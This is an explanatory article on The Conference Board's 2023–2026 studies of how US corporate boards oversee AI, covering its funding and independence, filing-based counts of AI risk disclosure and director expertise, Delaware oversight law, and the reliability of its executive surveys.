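# The Conference Board's studies of how corporate boards oversee AI

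## The Conference Board and the board's duty to oversee AI

The Conference Board is a US research and membership organisation for large businesses. Many people outside business know it for its monthly index of consumer confidence. Since 2023 its researchers have also studied how boards of directors deal with artificial intelligence (AI). Shareholders elect these boards to oversee a company's management. The researchers count what companies disclose in their filings, survey executives and hold closed discussions with members. Most of the companies they study belong to the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and most use AI without building it.

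### Who pays for the research

A group of prominent business leaders founded The Conference Board on 5 May 1916 at a hotel in Bronxville, New York. It was a time of labour unrest and growing inequality, and by the organisation's own account, the founders wanted a non-partisan, evidence-based response to the problems of a maturing capitalism. The Conference Board is a non-profit with charitable tax status. It had nearly 1,000 member companies and institutions at its centenary, and an undated profile from the Council for Inclusive Capitalism gives a figure of more than 1,200 companies. Business leaders also govern it, and according to its *Trustees* page, they have the same role as the directors of a for-profit company.

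The Conference Board took in $99.8 million in 2023, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the form that US non-profits file each year. Contributions and grants made up $8.4 million of that, and conferences and meetings, a category that also includes briefings and standing councils of executives, brought in $78.2 million. Research earned $6.0 million directly and cost $37.4 million, so the income from bringing executives together pays for most of the research.

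Much of this money probably comes from subscriptions, although the heading doesn't show that. The accounts in The Conference Board's *Annual and Societal Report 2020* split the income into $51.8 million of recurring revenue and $10.7 million from conferences and meetings. Their total is close to the $61.9 million of programme revenue for 2020 in ProPublica's *Conference Board Inc*, a page of data from the organisation's tax filings.

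The Conference Board's membership gives its researchers access to executives. An academic who writes to a company's general counsel to ask how well the board understands AI may well get no answer. The Conference Board can put the question to executives who already attend its meetings, and can promise them confidentiality. But it gives up some independence by relying on its members. This tension appears on its *People. Insights. Trust* page, which says that everything the organisation does "reflects the input of our members" and that people trust its work because it is "independent, nonpartisan, and nonprofit". With about a thousand members, no single company is likely to dictate a finding, but the companies it studies also fund it and can decline to renew their membership.

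How much this matters depends on the kind of study. Anyone with enough patience can recount the committees in public filings, so a slanted count would be fairly easy to catch. But outsiders can't check what executives said in a closed meeting, or which of their remarks the researchers chose to report. A less obvious bias arises because members take part mainly through their executives, so the organisation hears about boards largely from the people whom boards supervise.

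The Conference Board's AI work comes mostly from its Governance & Sustainability Center. The center's page lists its fields as corporate governance, sustainability, and corporate citizenship and philanthropy. Andrew Jones, a principal researcher there, has written most of the center's work on AI governance.

### How a US board works

Directors oversee the managers who run a company. They choose the chief executive, approve strategy and large commitments, and watch how management handles the main risks. They do not normally pick AI vendors or approve individual uses of a model. An S&P 500 board typically has ten to twelve members, most of them part-time outsiders. They learn about the company's AI largely from papers that management prepares.

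Boards divide their work among committees, small groups of directors with a defined area of oversight. The three standard ones are the audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and the outside auditor; the compensation committee, which sets executive pay; and the nominating or governance committee, which finds new directors and looks after the board's own rules. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025) reports that every company in the S&P 500 and the Russell 3000 (an index of about 3,000 US companies of all sizes) has an audit committee. Nearly all have the other two, and the exceptions exist partly because the Nasdaq exchange does not require a separate nominating committee.

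Beyond these three committees, boards have more freedom, and some add an executive, finance or sustainability committee. Large bank holding companies must have a risk committee, and nearly half of all financial firms have one, but elsewhere the audit committee usually oversees risk. Science and technology committees are newer, and The Conference Board connects their emergence with AI, data governance and the oversight of research and development.

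AI has no fixed place in this structure. One board may assign it to the audit committee because it is a risk, another to a technology committee because it is a technology, and a third may keep it with the full board because it affects strategy. A board would normally record the choice in a committee's charter, which sets out the committee's responsibilities.

### What filings reveal and what they leave out

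Outsiders learn most of what they know about a board from two documents, the proxy statement and the Form 10-K. The proxy statement (form DEF 14A) goes to shareholders before a vote and describes the directors and committees. Many companies include in it a skills matrix, a table of the skills the company attributes to its directors. The Form 10-K is the annual report that a public company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and one section describes the company's material risks. The Conference Board also draws on bylaws, committee charters and governance principles for its data on boards.

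The data firm ESGAUGE, which also serves companies, asset managers, law firms and pay consultants, extracts this information for The Conference Board. The two organisations publish the annual board practices report with the accounting firm KPMG's Board Leadership Center, the leadership advisers Russell Reynolds Associates, and a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware. KPMG and Russell Reynolds both sell services to boards, and a board that feels behind its peers is a likely customer. This may influence the report's commentary, but it is no reason to doubt the counts.

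The larger problem is that companies fill in the skills matrices in their own filings, and nobody examines the directors. The Conference Board calls this "a major caveat" and adds that such disclosures often signal a company's priorities as much as verified ability. The labels are also imprecise, so a tick under "technology" could mean a career in machine learning or a few years in charge of an IT budget.

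Companies can also choose not to disclose how their boards oversee AI. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the SEC recommended that companies disclose how they define AI, what mechanisms, if any, the board has for overseeing its use, and, where material, how they use it and with what effects. The recommendation is not binding. If a company doesn't disclose that its board discusses AI at every meeting, that board looks the same in the data as one that has never discussed it.

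Disclosure can change sharply while boards stay much the same. According to the board practices report, 98% of S&P 500 companies disclosed data on their directors' race and ethnicity in 2024, but 66% did in 2025. Few board seats had changed hands in between, but a court had struck down Nasdaq's rule on diversity disclosure, and companies had grown wary of public commitments on the subject. With AI, companies face pressure to disclose more. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote, asks in its 2026 guidelines for clear disclosure of the board's role from every company that develops or uses AI. A rise in the number of companies describing AI oversight could therefore reflect new oversight, better descriptions of what boards were already doing, or both.

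Lawyers write the risk section of the 10-K partly to protect the company, since shareholders who claim it misled them have a weaker case if it had warned of what went wrong. This biases the section toward listing more risks, and adding one is easy, so a long list is not evidence that anybody on the board has discussed them.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

Most US public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so that state's courts largely determine what directors owe to shareholders. The duty of oversight takes its name from *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system that brings important risks to the board's attention, and they must then attend to those risks. They breach the duty if they utterly fail to set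 up any such system or consciously ignore the one they have, but not if they are merely careless. *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that a company may shield its directors from damages for careless decisions but not for disloyal ones. A conscious failure of oversight counts as disloyalty because it shows bad faith, so directors can be personally liable for it. Such claims are very hard to prove, because the courts look for "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight".

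A company's own disclosure of AI risk matters because the case against directors depends heavily on what they knew. If a 10-K lists errors by AI systems as a material risk and such an error later causes a large loss, the directors can hardly say they were unaware of the possibility. A shareholder's lawyer will ask for the minutes of the meetings at which the board discussed the risk, and if there are none, their absence will support the shareholder's claim. The disclosure can therefore help the plaintiff in this kind of lawsuit, even though it helps the company defend against another kind. It does not prove bad faith, however, and a board that received and read regular reports on AI would be hard to sue on this ground even if its judgment turned out to be poor.

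Whether a court would hold directors liable over AI is an open question. Bafus, Bell and Grasso, in *AI in the Boardroom*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, write that directors have a duty to implement and monitor AI governance systems, particularly where AI is a "mission-critical" risk to the business. Another law firm, Akin Gump, also says the duty covers AI, but cites no decision in which a court has applied it to AI. The nearest precedents concern other risks. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against the directors of Boeing, whose board had no committee or regular process devoted to aircraft safety. In 2022 it dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that had suffered a major hack, because the facts alleged did not amount to bad faith. For a retailer or an insurer that uses AI in its operations, the SolarWinds case seems the closer analogy,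 and the legal danger to an ordinary director is probably smaller than suggested by the law firms, which sell advice on the matter.

Akin Gump points out that AI regulation is too fragmented to give directors a baseline for overseeing it. By contrast, a public company's audit committee must have a charter and consist of independent directors, so its members know at least the minimum that the rules require. Directors who cannot look up what they must do will want to know what other boards are doing, which partly explains the demand for The Conference Board's figures. Akin Gump itself cites one of The Conference Board's reports in its footnotes. But common practice is not a legal standard, and a board could match its peers on everything that can be counted while still ignoring what management told it.

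### The studies from 2023 to 2026

The Conference Board began this series on 27 June 2023, about seven months after the release of ChatGPT, with an hour-long online briefing, "The Governance of AI", for members of its Governance & Sustainability Center. The speakers were Dominique Shelton Leipzig, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, and Alonzo Barber, an associate general counsel at Microsoft. A shorter briefing on legal and regulatory developments in AI followed on 10 April 2024. The same briefing series had covered the Caremark duty in October 2021, before it included AI. The sessions drew on the speakers' expertise and the members' discussion, and used no data set. They took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

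The Conference Board published its counts of filings in the autumn of 2025. *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* is dated 3 October in the organization's *Governance & Sustainability Research & Insights* list and draws on the risk disclosures in companies' Forms 10-K. The board practices report, by Jones and his colleague Ariane Marchis-Mouren, followed on 17 November. It is the latest in an annual series on boards in general and covers AI among other topics. Its data come from proxy statements, Forms 10-K, Forms 8-K (notices of significant events) and committee charters as of 10 October 2025.

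The Conference Board's *From Principles to Practice: Governing AI in the Corporation*, published on 22 April 2026, draws on a survey of 130 leaders in corporate governance, sustainability and citizenship, and on closed discussions under the Chatham House Rule. Jones used these sources instead of the filings he had relied on before. Of all these studies, this one deals most directly with how companies govern AI, and it is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

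The most recent item is The Conference Board's press release *Fewer Fresh Faces are Entering Corporate Boardrooms* (3 November 2026). It covers the share of new directors who have never sat on a public company's board before, a measure that the 2025 report took from company filings. It relates only indirectly to AI, since it bears on where boards would find directors who know the technology.

Much of this work is hard to read in full. The briefings were for members only, and the public record of the 2023 session is little more than an agenda. The web page for the April 2026 report has a two-sentence abstract and a sign-in prompt. Outsiders therefore depend on press releases, summaries and the transcripts of podcasts and webcasts. The board practices report is easier to find than most, because Tonello (2025), in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, published a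 version of it on Harvard Law School's open forum on corporate governance. Second-hand accounts may add little. Morrison (2025), in *Benchmarking*, a post about the same report on a professional society's blog, repeats takeaways word for word from the report's opening list.

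## What company filings show about committees and director expertise

By December 2025, 83% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their filings, but companies attributed AI expertise to only 2.7% of their directors. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), the press release for its April 2026 report, calls the contrast "a gap in corporate board preparedness". But the two percentages measure different things, and others who read the same kinds of filing have found very different figures for expertise.

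### How The Conference Board makes its counts

For each count, ESGAUGE takes the filings available on a cut-off date and extracts facts such as whether a company's 10-K lists AI as a risk, which committees its board has, and which skills its proxy statement attributes to each director. The researchers then calculate shares for each index and year, using the share of companies for risks and committees. For skills, the November 2025 board practices report gives the share of independent directors, which excludes the chief executive and any other managers on the board.

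The count of AI risks covers 10-Ks available by 15 August 2025, and the board practices report covers filings up to 10 October 2025. The April 2026 report adds filings data as of December 2025 to its survey and closed discussions. All three therefore describe what companies disclosed in 2025 and exclude the proxy statements of spring 2026.

Most of the judgement is in coding directors' skills. In the board practices report, Jones and Marchis-Mouren list the filings they used, but not the rules for assigning a skill. If a proxy statement says a director ran a bank's data science team, a coder could record that as AI, technology or both. The choice hardly affects the figure for a large category like technology, but it matters a great deal for a small one like AI. If the coders also counted one in twenty of the "technology" directors under AI, the AI figure would nearly double.

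### AI in the risk section

In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a material risk. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) puts the share at 72% in mid-August 2025. By December it was 83%, an increase of about 55 companies in four months. Some of them probably filed late in the year because their financial years end in summer or early autumn, but The Conference Board does not explain the increase in either press release.

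The accounting firm EY found a similar level among the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. Its *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) covers the 80 that had filed both a proxy statement and a 10-K by 31 July 2025. Of these, 89% included AI among their risks, up from 69% a year earlier, but only 36% gave it its own risk factor. The others that included AI mentioned it under a different heading. If the S&P 500 is similar, many of the companies in the 83% added a few sentences on AI to an existing warning.

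Between 2023 and August 2025, the number of companies disclosing AI risks rose most steeply in financials (from 14 to 63), health care (from 5 to 47) and industrials (from 8 to 48). Damage to reputation was the most common worry, cited by 38% of the S&P 500. Within that group, 45 companies wrote about AI projects that fail to deliver, and 42 about errors by systems that deal with customers. One company in five mentioned cybersecurity, since AI gives attackers better tools and creates new points of entry. Another 41 companies cited changing regulation, and 24 cited disputes over intellectual property.

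### Which committee oversees AI

In *AI Governance*, a summary of the April 2026 report, Morrison writes that audit committees are still the most common overseers of AI, but that boards have shifted towards technology committees since 2023. Neither this summary nor the press release gives percentages. The finding probably comes from filings, since a single survey could hardly show a change over three years.

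In 2025, 40% of the Fortune 100 companies EY reviewed (32 companies) disclosed that at least one board committee oversaw AI, up from 11% in 2024. About 17 named the audit committee, the most common single choice, and 20 named another committee, so about five must have named both. EY also noticed that companies describe the work more fully, and more often write it into a charter, when a committee other than audit does it. In some cases, giving AI oversight to the audit committee may mean little more than adding an item to its long list of risks.

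When audit committees oversee AI, it is probably because they already oversaw cybersecurity. The audit committee oversees cybersecurity at 78% of the companies EY studied. ISS-Corporate, which sells governance advice and data to companies, reports in *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024) that some companies first made their audit committee responsible for technology risks such as cybersecurity and later added AI.

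ISS-Corporate defines AI oversight broadly, so its headline figures should be read with care. It counts a company if the proxy statement discloses board or committee responsibility for AI, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board. About 15% of the S&P 500 met this test in proxy statements filed between September 2022 and September 2023. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly One-Third of Large U.S. Companies Now Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2025) puts the share at 31.6% for 2024. But only 1.6% of companies in the first count, and 11% in the second, explicitly said that the board or a committee oversaw AI. Most of the rest qualified because a director had a background in AI, but that director may never have discussed the company's AI in a meeting. The share of companies with explicit disclosure is a better measure of oversight, and it also grew faster, rising about sevenfold between the two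 counts.

ISS-Corporate and EY seem to disagree about who oversees AI. ISS-Corporate found that among companies disclosing an explicit arrangement in 2024, the full board was the most common choice, whereas audit and risk committees had led in earlier years. EY ranks the audit committee first in 2025, partly because it counted only committees and so left out boards that oversee AI as a whole. Practice was also changing fast. Morrison (2025), in *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways*, cites another EY review which found that the number of S&P 500 companies naming a committee for AI more than tripled in the 2025 season, and that they usually named the audit committee.

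Smaller companies disclose much less. ISS, the parent of ISS-Corporate, advises shareholders on how to vote. Its *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) uses January 2026 data on 3,048 companies in the Russell 3000 and the S&P 500. Only 245 of them, or 8%, disclosed that their board oversees AI.

Technology committees remain uncommon, and estimates differ on how fast they are spreading. A Conference Board release, reposted as Jotup's *As Responsibilities Increase, US Corporate Boards are Taking a Fresh Look*, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies with science and technology committees rose from 10% in 2018 to 14% in 2023. Morrison (2025) cites an EY count of 7% in 2018 and 13% in 2025. According to *Questions for Boards on Emerging Technologies* (2026), EY now puts the share at 17%, up from 15% in 2022 and 10% in 2018. EY's older and newer figures can't both be right on the same definition,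 since they differ for 2018 and together imply that the share fell between 2022 and 2025. The newer figures are close to The Conference Board's, so EY may have changed its data source or begun to include science committees.

PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* also gives 17%, citing ESGAUGE data from 2026, and puts the 2021 share at 15%, a gain of about ten companies in five years. If so few boards have set up new technology committees, the shift since 2023 must be largely due to existing ones taking on AI. Technology companies are not especially likely to have these committees. Morrison notes that financial services companies are the most likely to have one, and Jones and Marchis-Mouren report that roughly 60% of information technology and communication services companies have three committees or fewer. A software company's board may well discuss AI more often than a bank's, even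 if only the bank has a technology committee.

Outsiders also learn little about who sits on a committee from its remit. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) uses ISS data from June 2026 on the non-executive directors of S&P 500 companies. Of the directors with AI skills, 46% sit on the audit committee, 42% on the compensation committee and 39% on the nominating committee. Directors with information security skills are more concentrated on audit committees. Boards seem to have matched directors to the task for cybersecurity, but not yet for AI.

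### How many directors have AI expertise

According to the April 2026 press release, disclosed AI expertise in the S&P 500 rose from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. Over the same period, cybersecurity expertise rose from 15% to 27% and technology expertise from 20% to 51%. The release mostly describes these figures as shares of directors, but one heading reads "51% of companies disclose tech skills among directors", which would make them shares of companies.

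Five hundred boards with an average of 10.8 directors, which is within the typical range for the index, have 5,400 seats. If 2.7% is a share of directors, about 146 of those seats are held by people with AI expertise, or about 132 if only independent directors count and each board has one executive member. If it is a share of companies, only 13 or 14 of the 500 have any AI expertise on the board.

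The percentages are almost certainly shares of directors, not companies. The board practices report, which counts independent directors, gives the same figures of 27% for cybersecurity in 2025 and 20% for technology in 2021. A count of companies would produce a much higher figure for technology, since Morgan Stanley finds that 96% of the index's boards have at least three non-executives with technology skills. ISS-Corporate found that 20% of S&P 500 companies, or about 100, had at least one director with AI expertise in 2024, whereas the AI percentage would mean only 13 or 14 companies if it were a share of companies.

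The board practices report puts the share of independent directors with technology expertise at 44% in October 2025, while the April 2026 release gives 51% of directors as of December. Companies file few proxy statements between those months, and the cybersecurity figure did not change. ESGAUGE may have widened the technology category, or the later figure may include executive directors. The Conference Board has not explained the difference in its press releases, so the 51% figure is less reliable than the others.

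The 2.7% is easier to reconcile with other findings when read as a share of directors. If 146 directors with AI expertise were spread at random over 500 boards, about a quarter of the boards would have at least one, a little above the 20% that ISS-Corporate found a year earlier.

EY's "nearly half" and The Conference Board's "under 3%" could describe almost the same boards. EY found AI in the description of director qualifications at 44% of its Fortune 100 companies, up from 26% in 2024. It counted companies where at least one director's biography cited AI, even in a single line (35%), and companies that named AI as a skill they wanted on the board, which they may not have had (15%). Only the 35% measures actual directors, and it amounts to 28 companies. If each had one such director on a board of about eleven, those directors would make up roughly 3% of all directors in EY's sample. EY also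 looked only at the largest companies.

| Who counted | Date of data | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | December 2025 | S&P 500 directors with AI expertise | 2.7% |
| ISS-Corporate | 2024 | S&P 500 companies with at least one such director | 20% |
| EY | July 2025 | Fortune 100 companies citing AI in at least one director's biography | 35% |
| ISS | January 2026 | Russell 3000 and S&P 500 companies with at least one director with AI skills | 16% |
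| Morgan Stanley, from ISS data | June 2026 | S&P 500 companies with at least one non-executive director with AI skills | 68% |
| Morgan Stanley, from ISS data | June 2026 | S&P 500 non-executive directors with AI skills | About 20% |

The last two rows are much harder to reconcile with the first. Morgan Stanley counts almost 700 directors with AI skills, nearly five times the number implied by The Conference Board's 2.7%. The data are six months newer and include the 2026 proxy season, when companies may have written much more about AI. But the share rose by only about one percentage point over the previous four years, so growth on that scale would be extraordinary. ISS most likely applies a looser test of what counts as an AI skill.

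Morgan Stanley's data also show that boards did not acquire these skills mainly by recruiting. Of the directors with AI skills, 62% had joined their board in 2022 or earlier, nearly the same as the 63% for all non-executive directors. Many of them must have joined before ChatGPT came out. EY likewise found in 2025 that most companies that added AI experience to directors' biographies did so for sitting directors. Some of these directors will have taken courses or worked with AI elsewhere, and others may have had the experience all along without the company mentioning it, but an outsider can rarely tell which from a filing.

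Much of the rise in technology expertise also comes from new descriptions of existing directors. New directors fill just under 9% of S&P 500 seats a year, according to The Conference Board, or about 35% over four years. Business Chief (2026), a trade magazine, cites a count by the search firm Spencer Stuart in which 46% of new S&P 500 directors had technology experience, nearly triple the share in 2021. Even if that 46% had applied in all four years and no departing director had a technology background, recruitment would have raised the overall share from 20% to only about 36%, well short of either 44% or 51%. The rest must come from sitting directors whose companies began to list the skill, or from changes in the coding.

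### Comparing 83% with 2.7%

Journalists have picked up the contrast between widespread AI risk and scarce AI expertise. Business Chief, for instance, likened it to wiring a building with smoke alarms and "hiring nobody who can smell smoke". The magazine correctly reads the 2.7% as a share of directors, but the comparison sets a share of companies against a share of people. A board of eleven with one AI expert has covered the subject about as well as most boards cover law, yet only 9% of its directors are AI experts. Even if every company in the S&P 500 had exactly one such director, the headline comparison would be 100% against 9%, which would still suggest a severe shortage.

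A fairer comparison uses the share of companies for both risk disclosure and director expertise. In The Conference Board's data, 83% of companies disclose AI as a risk and perhaps a quarter have a director with declared AI expertise. In the ISS data from June 2026, the second figure is 68%. The gap is therefore between 15 and nearly 60 percentage points, depending on the definition of expertise used.

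Companies also have different reasons for making the two disclosures. A company can add a warning about AI with almost no effort, so the first figure can rise quickly. To say that a named director has a skill, it needs at least some fact about that person's career, even if nobody checks it. Lawrence Cunningham, who heads the University of Delaware centre that worked on the board practices report, said in the same release as the turnover figures that it was "striking that few directors yet claim that skill".

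Some directors with AI expertise are probably listed only under "technology". Many skills matrices have a single column for technology, or for technology and innovation, so a former chief technology officer who has spent years on machine learning may be credited only with technology skills. Morgan Stanley found that directors with AI skills are more likely than others to have technology skills and to have been a chief technology officer, so the two groups overlap. But "technology" is too broad a category for the 51% to be used as a measure of AI expertise. The 2.7% is best read as a minimum, because it counts only directors whose companies had chosen by 2025 to list artificial intelligence among their skills.

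## What executives say about their boards

Filings can show which directors a company credits with AI expertise, but not how well the whole board understands AI, so The Conference Board surveyed executives for its April 2026 report. It found that 23% considered their board highly fluent in AI, 51% considered it moderately fluent, and 25% said it had low or no fluency. Most of these executives probably do not sit on the board they were judging.

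### The 130 executives and the closed discussions

Most of the 130 respondents work at large US public companies. They work in governance, sustainability and citizenship, which are also the fields of The Conference Board's Governance & Sustainability Center, so the center probably recruited them from its own members and contacts. In its public summaries, The Conference Board does not explain how it recruited them, when it ran the survey or how many people it asked. Some respondents may work for the same company, so the survey may cover fewer than 130 boards.

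The mix of jobs matters too, because the published figures combine answers from executives who have different amounts of contact with the board. A corporate secretary attends board meetings and usually writes the minutes, whereas a head of corporate philanthropy may see the directors once a year.

The Conference Board is more open about another survey, which it runs every year with the accounting firm PwC. PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026) covers 524 executives at US public companies who responded between September and November 2025. It includes the wording of each question, the number of people who answered it and the respondents' roles. Outsiders could judge the results of the survey of 130 much better if they had the same details for it.

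The closed discussions behind the April report took place in 2025, Jones says in *AI Is Scaling Fast*, a Conference Board podcast of 4 May 2026. The Chatham House Rule keeps speakers and their organisations anonymous, so an executive can admit that the board is struggling with AI without embarrassing the company.

Such discussions are good for learning how companies work and why they made certain choices, but not for measuring how common a practice is. In the podcast, Jones says the center is "hearing" that some companies treat AI agents, which can act across software systems with little supervision, as a separate category with its own controls. It's unclear from this how many companies do so. His percentages come from the survey and should be kept separate from such remarks.

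### How far to trust the fluency ratings

Even if The Conference Board had picked the 130 executives at random, the 23% who rated their boards highly fluent would be an imprecise estimate. For a share of 0.23 and 130 respondents, the standard error is √(0.23 × 0.77 / 130), or about 3.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about 7 points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 30%. The survey therefore can't show whether highly fluent boards are rarer than boards with low or no fluency, since about 30 respondents chose the top rating and about 32 the bottom one.

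This margin covers only random sampling error. A larger problem is that executives' ratings of a board depend heavily on how much they see of it. In the survey of 524 executives, 95% of those who sat on the board themselves rated its overall effectiveness excellent or good, compared with 71% of those who attended every meeting, 26% of those who attended some, and 17% of those who rarely dealt with the board. The overall share was 41%, but it would have been about a third without the board members, who made up 11% of respondents.

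PwC suggests that executives who see more of the board have a more nuanced view of it. But executives on the board were also partly rating themselves, and a board that invites managers to every meeting may be better run to begin with. Whatever the reason, a survey that reached mostly corporate secretaries could produce a very different result from one that reached mostly heads of sustainability. The effect might even be reversed for AI, since someone who hears the directors' questions every quarter has more chances to notice what the directors don't understand.

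It is also unclear what the respondents meant by fluency, because the public summaries don't define it. The Conference Board's press release uses "fluent", Morrison writes "AI literate" in her summary, and Jones speaks in the podcast of a board's "level of AI understanding". Jones says directors need to know where the company uses AI and plans to use it, which decisions it influences, and what the warning signs are. He adds that a fluent board must be able to ask management uncomfortable questions. Respondents might have given lower ratings if they had gone through that list first. A governance or sustainability executive may also know little about AI, and could mistake a director's confidence for knowledge.

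Members of The Conference Board pay for research and meetings on governance, so their companies are probably better governed than average. Executives who answer a survey on AI governance are also more likely to work at companies that have AI governance in place. Both effects would make large US companies look better governed than they are, especially on questions about formal arrangements such as councils and principles. The effect on the fluency ratings is harder to predict, because people who follow the subject closely may give lower ratings.

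A clear majority of respondents gave their boards less than the top rating, even though they probably work at better-governed companies than most. Boards in general are therefore probably not much more fluent. But the exact figure of 23% deserves little weight, and a change of a few points in a future survey would not be evidence of a real change.

### How boards learn about AI

According to Morrison, 67% of boards learn about AI through discussions in regular board or committee meetings, 49% through briefings by management or experts, and 42% through outside advisers. Formal education and recruiting AI experts are less common. Jones says few boards use tabletop exercises, in which directors rehearse their response to an imagined crisis.

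The 67% shows that AI comes up in meetings, but not how often or for how long. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), a press release on a global survey by the consulting firm and its partner BoardProspects, suggests that only about a quarter of boards discuss it at every meeting. The two findings are compatible, since a board that discussed AI once last year could count towards the 67%.

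Directors also depend on the managers they oversee for much of this learning, since those managers give many of the briefings and prepare the board's papers. Of the three common methods, only using outside advisers clearly gives directors a source separate from management, and fewer than half of the boards do so.

Twenty-six percent of the executives said their company would focus on strengthening board education or AI upskilling, and 21% said it would add directors with dedicated AI or technology expertise. The difference is about seven respondents, too few to show that companies prefer training to recruitment. In its heading for the 26% figure, The Conference Board says AI education "takes a backseat", but a company that already briefs its directors regularly may have no reason to plan more. The 21% figure includes technology expertise in general, so it does not mean that a fifth of boards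 will soon have an AI expert.

### What management gives the board to oversee

The survey also covered how management governs AI, which matters for oversight because directors can do little if nobody in the company keeps track of its AI.

Sixty-three percent of companies have company-wide AI principles or a framework. Jones describes these principles as broad statements on subjects like fairness, accountability and privacy. Companies apply them mainly through internal governance or risk frameworks (53%), employee training (53%) and system design (44%), and less through disclosure or supplier standards. The limited use of supplier standards is a significant gap because most large companies buy much of their AI from others. Principles give a board something to measure management against, but the 63% figure does not show whether boards approved them or hear about violations.

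Just over half (52%) have a central AI council or steering committee. Jones says that these councils usually include leaders from IT, legal, compliance, human resources and the business units, and that a technology or information executive typically chairs them. Another 29% have decentralised coordination, 7% coordinate AI within individual functions, and 12%, or about 16 respondents, reported no formal coordination. Directors can ask a council for an account of AI across the company, but the council is made up of managers and does not necessarily send the board reports. Without any coordination, directors may have to piece that account together themselves.

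About 70% of the executives said that AI appears in their company's enterprise risk inventory or on its heat map, a chart that typically ranks risks by likelihood and severity. Jones calls this "a clear mark of maturity", because a company can then rate AI, compare it with other risks and review it regularly. But the figure does not measure how highly companies rate the risk, and boards often see only the top of a long risk list, so AI could be listed without the directors seeing it.

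The 70% is also lower than the 83% of S&P 500 companies that list AI as a risk in their filings. The margin of error is about 8 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Some companies may be warning investors about a risk that they don't track internally. But the survey probably includes companies outside the index, and some respondents may not know what is on their company's heat map.

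Of the executives, 9% said their company was very prepared to comply with regulation, 58% somewhat prepared, 28% in the early stages and 5% not prepared. The press release puts the 9% figure under a heading about companies that are "fully prepared", a stricter standard than "very prepared". Morrison reports that 70% of companies align their AI governance with the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, 53% with the EU AI Act and 51% with new US state rules.

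Jones says that most respondents find the rules fragmented and hard to interpret, so a careful executive might choose "somewhat prepared" because nobody knows what the law will require. People also seem reluctant to pick the top answer on AI readiness in general. *Governance of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports a survey in which only 5% called their organisation very ready to deploy AI, and 32% somewhat ready. Deploying AI is different from complying with rules about it, but the 9% looks less alarming next to that result and is weak evidence that boards have neglected regulation.

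### What directors say themselves

PwC and the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), a membership body for directors, have both surveyed people inside the boardroom about AI. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covered about 600 directors of US public companies. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025) received 146 responses to its AI question. Not all of these came from directors, since NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2025) describes the respondents as "directors and others who serve the boards" of public companies. Both organisations sell training or advice to boards, so they too benefit from findings that directors have more to learn.

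| Subject | Executives surveyed by The Conference Board | Directors and others serving boards | Limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI | 23% call their board highly fluent | 71% say the board needs stronger AI skills (PwC) | A level against a priority |
| Time in meetings | 67% say the board learns in regular meetings | 62% set aside time for the full board to discuss AI (NACD) | Similar questions, but NACD's data are older |
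| Education | 26% plan more board education or AI upskilling | 18% have an AI education plan for directors (NACD) | Future plans against steps already taken |
| Recruitment | 21% plan to add AI or technology expertise | 27% call specialised expertise very important in the next director (PwC) | PwC's answer also covers fields such as sustainability |
| Principles | 63% have company-wide principles or a framework | 36% say the board adopted an AI governance framework (NACD) | The company's action against the board's |
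| Risk | About 70% have AI in the risk inventory | 49% say the board assessed AI risks (NACD) | The company's action against the board's |

PwC's finding that 71% of directors chose AI as a skill their board needed to strengthen broadly supports the executives' view. Directors could choose up to three skills, and PwC's *Governing what's next* (2026) reports that they named AI more than twice as often as the next skill. The answers show that AI is the most commonly named gap, but not how large that gap is. A director who thinks the board understands AI quite well might still choose it because the technology changes so fast. The 71% therefore can't be compared directly with the 77% of executives who did not call their board highly fluent.

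Executives and directors also agree that cybersecurity is the main AI risk. In The Conference Board's survey, 58% of executives cited cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy, 28% operational and implementation problems, and 27% legal liability. Of the directors PwC surveyed, 69% chose cybersecurity, privacy or intellectual property, which PwC combined into one answer. The next most common answers were large investments without clear returns (44%) and too much reliance on AI outputs (35%). The two lists differ too much to show whether directors worry more about money than executives do.

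Three-quarters of The Conference Board's respondents expect AI to disrupt employment on a large scale within three years, and 41% expect it to worsen inequality. Yet they ranked workforce risks well below cybersecurity as a concern for their own company. Perhaps they see the disruption as a problem for society, or expect their company to gain from it, since 80% also predict lasting productivity gains across the economy. Still, 53% of NACD's respondents said their board had asked management how AI could affect the company's future workforce needs.

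Directors may judge their own boards too generously, because people tend to be kind to groups they belong to. Of the directors surveyed by PwC, 49% said their board's assessments of its own performance were not candid enough. Directors can be blunt in a confidential survey, however. In PwC's, 55% thought at least one colleague should be replaced, and 39% of these cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% a year earlier. Even so, 81% of all directors called a fit with the board's culture very important in choosing the next member, three times the share for specialised expertise. This makes it doubtful that recruitment will quickly fill the gap in AI knowledge.

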